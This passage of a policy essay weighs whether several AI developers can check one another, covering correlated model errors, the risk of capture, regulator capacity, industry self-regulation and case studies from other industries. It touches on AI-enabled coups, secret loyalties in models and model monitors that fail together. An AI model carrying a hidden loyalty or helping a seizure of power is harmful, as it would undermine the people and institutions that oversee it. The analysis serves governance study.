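Governments are probably a stronger link between developers. American labs answer to the same president and security laws, so an emergency order that put one under political control could do the same to the others. Davidson and colleagues name heads of state among the most likely leaders of an AI-enabled coup. Nobody has measured how strongly these ties would make developers fail together.

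If a government plans to use one company's AI model to check another's, it matters how often the two make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. The best models, which a government would most want as checks, therefore tend to make the most similar mistakes.

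Larger panels help less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ carries the information of

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may be matters of opinion.

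In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, while a calculation that allowed for the correlation between each pair of models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even the low end is above the prediction. Pairwise comparisons therefore seem to understate how often all models fail at once, which matters when an error gets through only if every check fails.

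Choosing models from different companies reduces their shared errors only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version of the test it rose slightly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) argues that the number of providers is a poor guide to whether models will fail together. It found that, under majority vote, groups of five models selected for differences in how they produced their answers gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than comparable groups.

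The same mathematics shows what shared causes would do to the two calculations. For two developers, Gorbett and colleagues' formula makes the chance that both fail

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their separate chances of failing and ρ is the correlation. If each has a 10% chance of capture and ρ is 0.26, the result is 3.3% instead of 1%. That correlation comes from errors on test questions, so borrowing it for the capture of companies is only an illustration.

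With three or more developers, the correlation between pairs does not determine the result, so the table below assumes a common cause. Each developer still has a 10% chance of capture, but 3 percentage points of that come from an event that captures all of them at once, such as an emergency order. Of each developer's 5% chance of a reckless release, 1.5 points come from something that affects them all, such as a flaw in a safety test that every lab trusts. In both cases, the correlation between any two developers is just under 0.3.

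| Developers | At least one reckless release, independent | At least one reckless release, common cause | Capture of every developer, independent | Capture of every developer, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 12% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 40% | 31% | Almost 0 | 3.0% |

A common cause of failure slightly lowers the risk of a reckless release, because the developers' failures overlap. But it raises the risk of capture much more. With three developers, the risk of capture is 30 times as high as it would be if they failed independently, and adding more developers barely reduces it. Most of the protection against capture comes from the second developer. On these numbers, a third is worth having only if an abuse of power would be at least five times as bad as a reckless release, or seven times as bad if the developers' failures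 share causes.

Models copied from a leader's offer even less protection against a concentration of power. Kim and colleagues found that when two related Llama models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. Two models from Google and the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although neither company had publicly described a direct link between the models. A buyer that uses two such models may in effect depend on a single supplier. Distillation might carry a leader's flaws into a follower's model, though it is unclear whether a secret loyalty would survive the process. The leader can also easily hold back a follower that depends on copying. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, covered attempts at distillation as well as AI research.

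### How near the frontier a check must be

A rival that only has to give customers an alternative can be some way behind the leader. In an appendix to their Forethought analysis, Davidson and Hadshar suggest limiting this gap by requiring the leader to sell its rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best model. Effective computation is computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

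At current rates of progress, a tenfold gap in effective computation amounts to about ten months. According to Epoch AI, the computation used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. Davidson and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold a year. Together, these trends make effective computation grow about 15-fold a year. Today's best open-weight models are roughly four months behind the frontier, well under ten months.

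The limit shrinks if AI takes over AI research. In Davidson's scenario of three years' progress in four months, a tenfold gap would open in about five weeks. A follower four months behind would be three years behind at the earlier pace of progress. It might still sell useful software, but its experts could probably not tell whether the leader's newest systems were safe or secretly loyal, and its own systems could not counter them. So a developer that could act as a check in 2026 might not be able to when it mattered most, unless it had access to the leader's models.

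Few entrants would meet the tenfold limit on their own. At the end of 2025, xAI had more than a third of OpenAI's computing power, so it qualified. FutureSearch forecasts that in 2028 Ineffable Intelligence will have a sixteenth of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so it would not qualify unless its algorithms were much better.

A public computing commons might qualify, but it would be expensive. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025 and used about half of its computing for research. A tenth of that research computing is 85,000 chips, which would cost about $1.5 billion a year to rent at $2 an hour per chip. One of the European Union's planned gigafactories, with about 100,000 chips, would be large enough. But the leaders' computing power is growing quickly, so the commons would have to grow at the same pace to keep qualifying. It would also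 need researchers who could use the chips as well as OpenAI's do.

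## How the number of developers affects regulators and self-regulation

Rival developers can check one another only if outsiders can see what each is doing. Those outsiders are mostly government testers, and a testing body doesn't get more staff when a new lab opens.

### The work each developer brings

Before testers can examine an unreleased model, they need an agreement with the company, secure access to the model and engineers who will answer questions. Afterwards they have to check whether the company fixed the problems they found. Much of this work must be repeated for each company, however few models it releases.

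Britain's AISI is probably the best-resourced government tester, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tested over 30 models in about its first two years. Its annual budget would pay for less than a fifth of Grok 4's final training run. The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started with much less, since Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, but that included lawyers and policy officers.

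If four labs each replaced their best model every three months, the pace Korinek and Vipra saw in late 2024, they would release sixteen new models a year. A reviewer with capacity for fifteen would fall one short, and a fifth lab would add four more models a year.

The number of models that might need testing is growing too. Lawmakers usually identify these models by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. Grok 4 is well above both thresholds, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is at a little over half the European one. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above the European threshold by June 2025. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that year that there would be between 103 and 306 by the end of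 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. Steady growth from 30 towards the first range would mean roughly 50 to 80 now, but this is an interpolation, and many companies don't publish how much computation they use.

Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover about 15 models a year, close to the number AISI has managed.

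There are far fewer developers than models. About two dozen companies signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, but most do not train models near the frontier. Epoch AI's survey of computing power covered only five frontier developers.

A rough calculation shows why each extra developer matters. Let a testing body have K weeks of staff time a year, and let each of n developers take up c weeks in negotiation and follow-up and release m models. The time left for testing each model is

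(K − nc)/(nm)

A hundred testers working 45 weeks a year provide 4,500 weeks of work (K). If handling each developer takes 150 of those weeks (c) and each developer has five models (m), five developers leave 150 weeks of testing for each model and ten leave 60. Doubling the number of developers cuts testing per model by 60% rather than half, because the additional developers also take up handling time. If the five newcomers each need twice as much handling as an established developer, each model gets 45 weeks.

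Deterrence weakens when a regulator can't test every release. If a lab saves $20 million by skipping safety work and testers check half of all releases, a fine of $40 million cancels the expected gain. If they can check only a quarter, the fine has to be $80 million, which a startup may not be able to pay.

Newcomers also have no safety record, and building one takes years. If half of new labs were careful, with a 5% chance of a serious incident each year, and half were careless, with a 30% chance, a lab with no incidents in its first year would have only a 58% chance of being careful. That would rise to 71% after three years without an incident and 82% after five. AI changes too quickly for regulators to wait that long, so they would have to examine a new lab closely at the start.

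Not every startup adds to the oversight workload. A company that builds products on another company's model doesn't add a frontier model. A fast follower does add models, but testers will already have seen most of their dangerous capabilities in the leaders' models. Testing also has economies of scale, because a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons costs much less to run on a tenth model than to design. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, partly for this reason. But the cost of reading a company's training records and judging its internal safeguards doesn't fall with scale.

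Having several developers also helps regulators. An agency that oversees one company has to take that company's word for what is feasible. If it oversees three, and two of them manage a safeguard that the third calls impossible, the agency can press the third to adopt it. The economist Andrei Shleifer called this yardstick competition in 1985. Overseeing several firms also makes the agency less dependent on any one firm's expertise, which lowers the risk of regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. But most of these benefits come with the second and third developers, and the testing work keeps growing after that.

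### Why small groups find it easier to agree

If governments can't test every developer, developers might police one another. Economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why this is easier for a few firms than for many.

Suppose a shared set of safety tests costs $15 million and is worth $60 million to the industry because it would prevent accidents that hurt every firm's business. With three equal firms, each gets $20 million of the benefit, so any of them would gain by paying for the tests alone. With five, each gets $12 million, so no firm would pay unless others did too. Olson thought a fairly small group could still fund the tests, because its members notice who isn't contributing. In a large group nobody notices, so somebody has to force members to contribute or reward them for it.

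This argument depends more on the largest firm's market share than on the number of firms. A lab with half the market gains $30 million from the tests and would pay for them even if nine small rivals benefited without paying. Small entrants therefore needn't stop the leaders from funding joint safety work. Restraint is harder, because three labs can pay for a test without a fourth but can't slow the frontier if an equally advanced fourth lab carries on.

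Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They point out that firms' failure to cooperate is often good for everyone else. Customers benefit from a price war, for example, even though the sellers would all like it to stop. But a race to the bottom on safety hurts the public as well as the companies. Askell and her colleagues stress that companies can agree on a level of safety work and still compete on research.

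They name five conditions that help firms cooperate: firms trust one another, they gain a lot if everyone cooperates, they lose a lot if nobody does, a firm that cooperates alone doesn't lose much, and a firm that cheats alone doesn't gain much.

Entry mostly affects whether labs can trust each other to be careful. In a simple example, a lab gets a payoff of 10 if every lab is careful, and 8 if it cuts corners while all the others are careful. If at least one other lab cuts corners, it gets 4 if it also cuts corners and 0 if it is careful. Being careful is better only if the lab is more than two-thirds sure that all its rivals will be careful. If it is 85% sure of each rival, independently, it is 72% sure that two rivals will both be careful and 61% sure that three will. So an agreement would hold among three labs and fail among four.

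In the same example, if a careful lab with a careless rival got a payoff of 2 instead of 0, it would need to be only 50% sure that the other labs would be careful, and an agreement could hold among five labs. Rules that quickly release every lab from the agreement once one breaks it would raise the payoff in this way, because a careful lab could react before falling far behind.

Askell and her colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain from speed too, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for failures. If that is right, agreements among AI developers would work best as a supplement to regulation.

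### Nuclear operators and chemical makers

Two American industries set up schemes to police themselves after a disaster, with quite different results.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led the utilities to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO sends teams that include engineers from other utilities to inspect and grade each plant about every two years. It doesn't publish the grades, but the chief executives learn one another's results at a yearly meeting, and the industry's own insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in 1990.

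Nobody can say how much of that INPO caused, because federal rules tightened at the same time and no operator stayed outside INPO for comparison. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty, and the utility's top executives were gone within about a year. Joseph Rees, whose *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known account of INPO, thinks much of its authority came from the regulator's backing.

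More than 50 utilities joined INPO, so it wasn't a small group. They shared a fate, as Rees's title suggests, because another accident at any plant might have closed every plant. They also hardly competed, since each sold power in its own territory, so a utility that spent more on safety didn't lose customers to one that spent less. AI labs may share a fate after a serious accident, but they compete for the same customers.

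In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, required its members to join Responsible Care, a programme in which they promised to follow codes on pollution, process safety and other matters. In the programme's early years, the association didn't send inspectors or expel anyone for breaking the codes.

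Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using federal records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. The firms that joined tended to pollute more than similar firms, and after joining they improved more slowly than the firms that stayed out. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. Such a programme may even attract the firms that most need a better reputation.

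Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme. They found that membership raised toxic pollution by about 16% but, in a separate paper, that it cut accidents by more than half. Accidents damage a member's own plant, while pollution mostly affects its neighbours, so members seem to have kept the promises that served them, much like the Chilean drivers who repaired their brakes but not their exhausts. A self-regulating AI industry would probably do better at protecting its model parameters from theft than at stopping its customers from defrauding other people.

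### The White House accord and the planned standards body

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

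Trump's AI accord carries no penalties and creates no legal duties, though he called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The outside audits are its most useful part. However, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (The News International, 2026) says each company partners with an auditor, which seems to let companies choose their own auditors, the way borrowers choose their rating agencies.

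Six signatories are a small group by Olson's standards, and one of them, Nvidia, has unusual leverage. It could in principle delay chip shipments to a company that broke its commitments, although it would lose sales and probably be sued. Microsoft, Amazon and the labs founded since 2024 have not signed.

In a more ambitious effort, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are creating a standards body, OpenAI said on 15 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, The Information later reported (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards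 Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies have not yet set out how SAFA would enforce these standards.

SAFA is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry, brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and a federal agency supervises it. SAFA as planned would have no such supervisor, and membership would be voluntary.

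The labs first wanted a body with federal oversight. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of the same reporting, attributes the failure of that plan to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who both later signed the voluntary accord. Some members of the working group doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want more tests to supplement its own. SAFA would also decide which models count as frontier models. The first round would probably not include Meta and many open-source developers, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later.

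| Body | Members | Who checks | Penalty | Government regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Every nuclear operator | Teams from INPO and other utilities | Higher premiums, pressure from peers | Yes, with power to shut plants |
| Responsible Care, early years | Members of the trade association | The members themselves | None in practice | Only for ordinary pollution and safety law |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal teams and an outside auditor | None | None for the accord itself |
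| SAFA, as planned | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Undecided | Not set out | None |

On this comparison, the accord resembles Responsible Care with an auditor added, and SAFA could still go either way.

Entry also limits what three founders can do by themselves, because each capable newcomer close to the frontier shortens the pause they can safely agree on. The best open-weight models are three to four months behind, so if the founders paused for six months, followers might catch up and pass them. Followers that depend on distillation would stall, but nobody knows how many do. A six-week delay, like Anthropic's, avoids this problem because it is short.

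The Open Secure AI Alliance, a much larger group, is also writing rules. It had more than 120 members when it proposed guidelines in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Guidelines for 120 members leave nobody out, but by Olson's argument they would be hard to enforce.

### The proposed antitrust exemption

American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new models looks a lot like a cartel's promise to cut output. Safety is a poor defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that a group can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Companies that lose such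 cases can owe three times the damage they caused.

Courts have reason to be suspicious, because whatever helps firms keep a safety agreement also helps them keep a price agreement. In the textbook model of a cartel, n equal firms share the profit. A firm that cheats takes all of it until the others notice, and after that nobody earns anything. Keeping the agreement pays if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

where δ is the value of a dollar of next period's profit, measured in today's dollars. The bar is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.83 for six. If cheating stays hidden for three periods instead of one, the bar for six firms rises to 0.94. Fewer members and better monitoring make any agreement more stable, whether it protects the public or robs it.

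In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to settle part of this, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which concerns the sharing of information about the risks of frontier models. According to PolicyRisk, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only for security, the attorney general could still ask a court to stop them, and fixing prices or dividing up markets would remain illegal. Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives) would also protect companies that exchange information to coordinate "strategies to reduce" security risks through delay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

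Supporters of the bill say current antitrust law scares companies away from useful cooperation. Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that the bill would remove this deterrent for legitimate security work. The software industry's trade association, quoted by Capitol Releases, calls the bill an extension of the 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

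The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that most of this doesn't need a waiver, because several existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

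How much an antitrust exemption would change probably depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing news of an attack doesn't restrain trade, so it needs little protection. A joint delay is much closer to the engineers' ban on price bidding, so an exemption would make the most difference there.

### The charge that safety bodies become moats

Critics think the leading companies want a moat, a lasting advantage that keeps rivals out. The Trump administration has called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts their sincerity because they are asking for safety rules and an antitrust shield together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern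 the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a different structure for safety talks.

Established companies have used safety standards to block competitors before. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, learned that a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit in its model code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it failed by 394 votes to 390. Many local governments copied the code into law, so the vote kept the cheaper plastic pipe out of much of the market. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel makers could be sued for this under antitrust law.

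SAFA's founders could do something similar without packing a meeting, since they would write the standards. If they required an expensive audit, it would burden a startup far more than it would Anthropic. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) presents the exemption bill mainly as a defence against distillation by foreign adversaries, but shared defences would stop a startup in Paris as easily as a laboratory in Beijing.

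Part of the reply is that the founding companies would bear the first costs. If Meta and most open-source developers fall outside the first round, so do small firms, and a startup would face the standards only once its models were capable enough to be dangerous. The bill also requires companies to prove their good faith, which the steel makers probably could not have done.

The charge that safety measures protect incumbents fits some measures better than others. A pause by the leaders lets their followers catch up, so it does little on its own to protect them from competition, although it would save them money while it lasted. Certification, restrictions on distillation and the definition of a frontier model all give incumbents a chance to shift costs onto newcomers. Small firms most need a vote on those decisions, or a regulator that can overrule the founding firms.

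The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, offers little evidence on whether self-regulation shuts out newcomers, because there were few to shut out. For about three decades after the Three Mile Island accident, no American utility ordered a new reactor that it went on to build.

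## Safety failures in fragmented and in concentrated industries

Some regulators oversee thousands of small firms, and others oversee two or three that the public can't do without. Two cases from fragmented industries and three from concentrated ones illustrate how both kinds of regulator have failed badly. People remember these cases because something went wrong, so they are better evidence about how failures start and spread than about how often they happen.

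### Compounding pharmacies

A compounding pharmacy mixes medicines to order, for example when a patient is allergic to an ingredient in the standard product. In 2012 the United States had roughly 7,500 specialist compounding pharmacies, and about 3,000 of them made sterile drugs such as injections. State pharmacy boards licensed and inspected the pharmacies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversaw drug manufacturers, which need its approval for each product.

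The New England Compounding Center (NECC) in Massachusetts held a pharmacy licence but sold drugs in bulk to clinics around the country. Senate HELP Committee staff reported in November 2012 that a fungus had contaminated three lots of its steroid for spinal injections, more than 17,000 doses. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Oversight Improves After Contaminated Compounded Drugs Killed Dozens, but Risks Remain* (2017), NECC had shipped the contaminated lots to more than 20 states. A year after the outbreak began, the CDC (2013) had counted 751 infections and 64 deaths.

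Federal and state inspectors found problems with NECC's sterile drugs after patients fell ill in 2002, a decade before the outbreak, but in 2006 Massachusetts dropped a proposed reprimand in return for an outside review. The FDA sent a warning letter that December and did not inspect again before the outbreak. The agency's powers were also unclear. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO report lends support to drive to regulate drug compounding by FDA* (2013) describes how contradictory rulings by two federal courts forced the FDA to treat compounders differently in different parts of the country.

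In November 2013 Congress created a legal category, the outsourcing facility, for firms that compound drugs in bulk for hospitals and clinics. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, explains that these facilities must report patients' bad reactions and follow the same production standards as manufacturers. In exchange, they don't need approval for each drug. But registration is voluntary, so a pharmacy that sells in bulk illegally can still escape notice.

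The law seems to have worked fairly well. *Most Hospitals Obtain Compounded Drugs From Outsourcing Facilities*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that hospitals mostly buy from the facilities that have to meet the higher standard. In 2017 injections from a Texas compounder damaged the eyesight of at least 43 people, but nothing on the scale of 2012 has happened since. Such disasters were also rare before the law, so this is only mild evidence.

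After the law passed, GAO, the audit office of Congress, surveyed state regulators and found that they collected some data on the number of compounders but none on how much each produced. Without production figures, it is hard to tell a neighbourhood pharmacy from a drug factory.

Small compounders can also be useful. When the makers of the weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide couldn't meet demand, compounders supplied copies. The FDA has since declared the shortages over. It has also warned some compounders for using unsuitable ingredients and others for implying that their copies were the same as approved drugs.

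### Small coal mines in China

In the 1990s China had tens of thousands of small coal mines, many unlicensed or run by villages and townships. *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (Yang, Krul and Sims, 2022) cites an estimate that the death rate at township and village mines was almost ten times that at large state mines. According to the journalist Hou, coal mining killed 7,000 people in 2002.

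From the late 1990s the government closed small mines in several waves, and from 2006 it encouraged large state companies to take over many of the rest. Supervision also became stricter, as mines came to need six licences from various authorities and local officials' pay and promotion came to depend partly on the number of deaths in their area. Deaths per million tonnes of coal fell from 3.85 in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019.

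Closing the most dangerous mines can explain only part of this fall. Suppose small mines produced a quarter of the coal in 2001 and had ten times the death rate of large ones. An average of 3.85 deaths per million tonnes then implies a rate of about 1.2 at large mines and 12 at small ones. If every small mine had closed and the large ones had not changed, the average would have fallen only to 1.2. For it to reach 0.08, the large mines must also have become much safer, unless officials left many deaths out of the figures.

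Some deaths are certainly missing from the official figures. Yang and colleagues collected 180 cases of concealed accidents. After a blast killed 34 miners and a rescuer at the Lijiawa mine in 2008, mine officials helped move the bodies and paid journalists 2.6 million yuan. The public didn't learn of the disaster for 85 days. Cover-ups continued at large and legal mines after the closures. Geng and Saleh (2015), in *Challenging the emerging narrative*, estimate that official figures may understate deaths by a factor of five. But even if the 2019 death rate was five times too low and the 2001 rate was exact, the true rate would still have fallen by about 90%. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, also thinks it almost impossible that the figures hide a lack of improvement.

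Researchers disagree about why coal mine deaths in China fell. China Labour Bulletin's *Deaths from coal mine accidents in China fall to new low* credits mine closures and weaker demand for coal, and gives little credit to new safety measures. Wright accepts that economic development and a changing labour market helped, but considers government policy central to the speed and size of the improvement.

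Mergers also change who owns a mine faster than they change how it operates. In 2021, after a series of fatal accidents, the major coal province of Shanxi began a four-month inspection of small and midsize mines that state companies had absorbed. Caixin's *China’s Coal Hub Tries to Tackle Issues Unresolved in Earlier Consolidation* (2021) describes the problems as left over from the mergers. Hou reports that China has closed or changed the status of 90% of its small independent pits, but many of the survivors operate as they always did.

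In May 2026 a gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi killed 82 workers, a third as many as died in all of China's coal mines in 2022. The national regulator had put the mine on a list of disaster-prone mines in 2024 (ABC News, *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion*, 2026). The county's party chief had inspected it a few months before the blast (Zhang, *In China’s coal country, party chief called to account*, 2026). Investigators are now looking into the party chief and the province's top mine-safety official. The government had evidently identified the mine as dangerous, but its inspectors didn't stop it from operating.

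### Are small firms more dangerous?

American workplace rules are lighter for small firms. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) doesn't routinely inspect workplaces with ten or fewer employees in low-hazard industries, and Congress bars it from enforcing its rules on most farms of that size. ITIF (2012), a think tank that opposes special treatment for small business, lists other exemptions, including from reporting accidents at work. Since July 2025, OSHA has cut fines by 70% for firms with up to 25 employees.

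Very small workplaces report fewer injuries per worker than medium-sized ones. But a team at RAND led by John Mendeloff found in 2006 that death rates were higher in small workplaces than in large ones. A death is much harder to conceal than a broken finger, so small firms probably fail to report many of their injuries.

Inspections seem to reduce injuries. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied California workplaces that OSHA's state counterpart had chosen at random for inspection. In 2012 they reported that injuries there fell by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces that it hadn't chosen, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Inspecting small firms less often therefore probably harms some workers' health, though it also saves money that inspectors can spend elsewhere.

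The law professor Richard Pierce argued against special treatment for small firms in *Small Is Not Beautiful* (1998). Many regulations exist to correct externalities. If small firms cause more injuries and pollution per dollar of output, Pierce reasoned, exempting them from these rules makes their products artificially cheap and moves business to the firms that do the most harm. Legal Planet's *Environmental Law’s Antitrust Paradox* (2021) makes a similar argument about the environment, citing dry cleaning as an industry in which a few large firms might pollute less than many small ones.

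Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, gives the economic case for exemptions. Part of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed, while the benefit generally grows with the size of the firm. Suppose a rule costs a firm F a year whatever its size and v for each worker, and prevents harm worth b for each worker. The rule does more good than harm only in firms with more than

F/(b − v)

workers. If F is $40,000, v is $200 and b is $1,000, the break-even size is 50 workers. If Pierce is right that small firms are more dangerous, b is higher for them. Doubling it to $2,000 lowers the break-even size to about 22. So even on Pierce's view of the harm, some exemption can make sense, though a smaller one. Bradford concedes in turn that the case for exemptions becomes less clear after allowing for practical problems such as transaction costs.

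Strict rules may also reduce the number of small firms. Sullivan (2025), who favours lighter regulation for them, cites work by Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards. They linked a 10% increase in regulation of an American industry to a fall of about 0.5% in its number of small firms, but found no such link for large firms.

Bradford's formula assumes that a firm's capacity for harm grows with its size, which was not true of NECC. The formula could fit an AI startup even less well, because forty people can publish an open-weight model that millions download. Neither staff numbers nor revenue would be a good measure of the harm such a startup could cause.

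### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all of the world's large passenger jets. In 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was about to order new, fuel-efficient jets from Airbus. Boeing responded by putting larger engines on its 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft. The engines tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed it down. A fault in a single sensor could set off MCAS repeatedly, which contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 that killed 346 people.

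The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' engineers do some safety checks on its behalf, because it doesn't have enough staff or expertise to do them all. Until 2009, the Boeing engineers doing these checks reported to the FAA, but afterwards they reported to Boeing managers. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. During development, Boeing also made the plane's MCAS flight-control software about four times as powerful, and some FAA officials assessing it didn't know.

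Boeing had strong reasons to play down the software. Investigators for the House of Representatives found in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. They also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of responding engineers who did checks for the FAA reported potential undue pressure.

This was a case of regulatory capture without bribery. The FAA relied on Boeing's knowledge, and Boeing paid the people who checked the aircraft for the FAA. Something similar could happen in AI if a government relied on the leading labs to design safety tests and run them on their own models.

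The FAA was also slow to ground the aircraft. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying, with new instructions for pilots, while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, the United States grounded it two days later than China did. U.S. airlines could not fly it again for 20 months.

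In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' engineers who act on its behalf and banned managers from interfering with them. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's workers had left out four bolts. Nobody died, but Boeing's quality problems had clearly continued after the reform. The FAA limited Boeing's production but did not stop it. Airlines had thousands of aircraft on order, and Airbus could not have supplied them quickly.

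### Baby formula and flu vaccine

Four companies sold about 90% of the baby formula in the United States in 2022, and one Abbott factory in Sturgis, Michigan, made about a fifth of the national supply. A former employee sent the FDA a complaint about the factory in October 2021. Inspectors didn't arrive until the end of January, when they found *Cronobacter*, bacteria that can kill newborns. Abbott recalled its products in February and stopped production.

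Four babies who drank formula from Abbott's factory fell ill and two of them died, but tests did not match the bacteria from the babies to those in the factory. The factory's closure had much wider effects. By early May, 43% of formula products were out of stock, according to the retail tracker Datasembly. The government flew in formula from Europe and let foreign companies sell products that the FDA had not previously accepted. Abbott reopened the factory in June under a court-approved agreement with the government.

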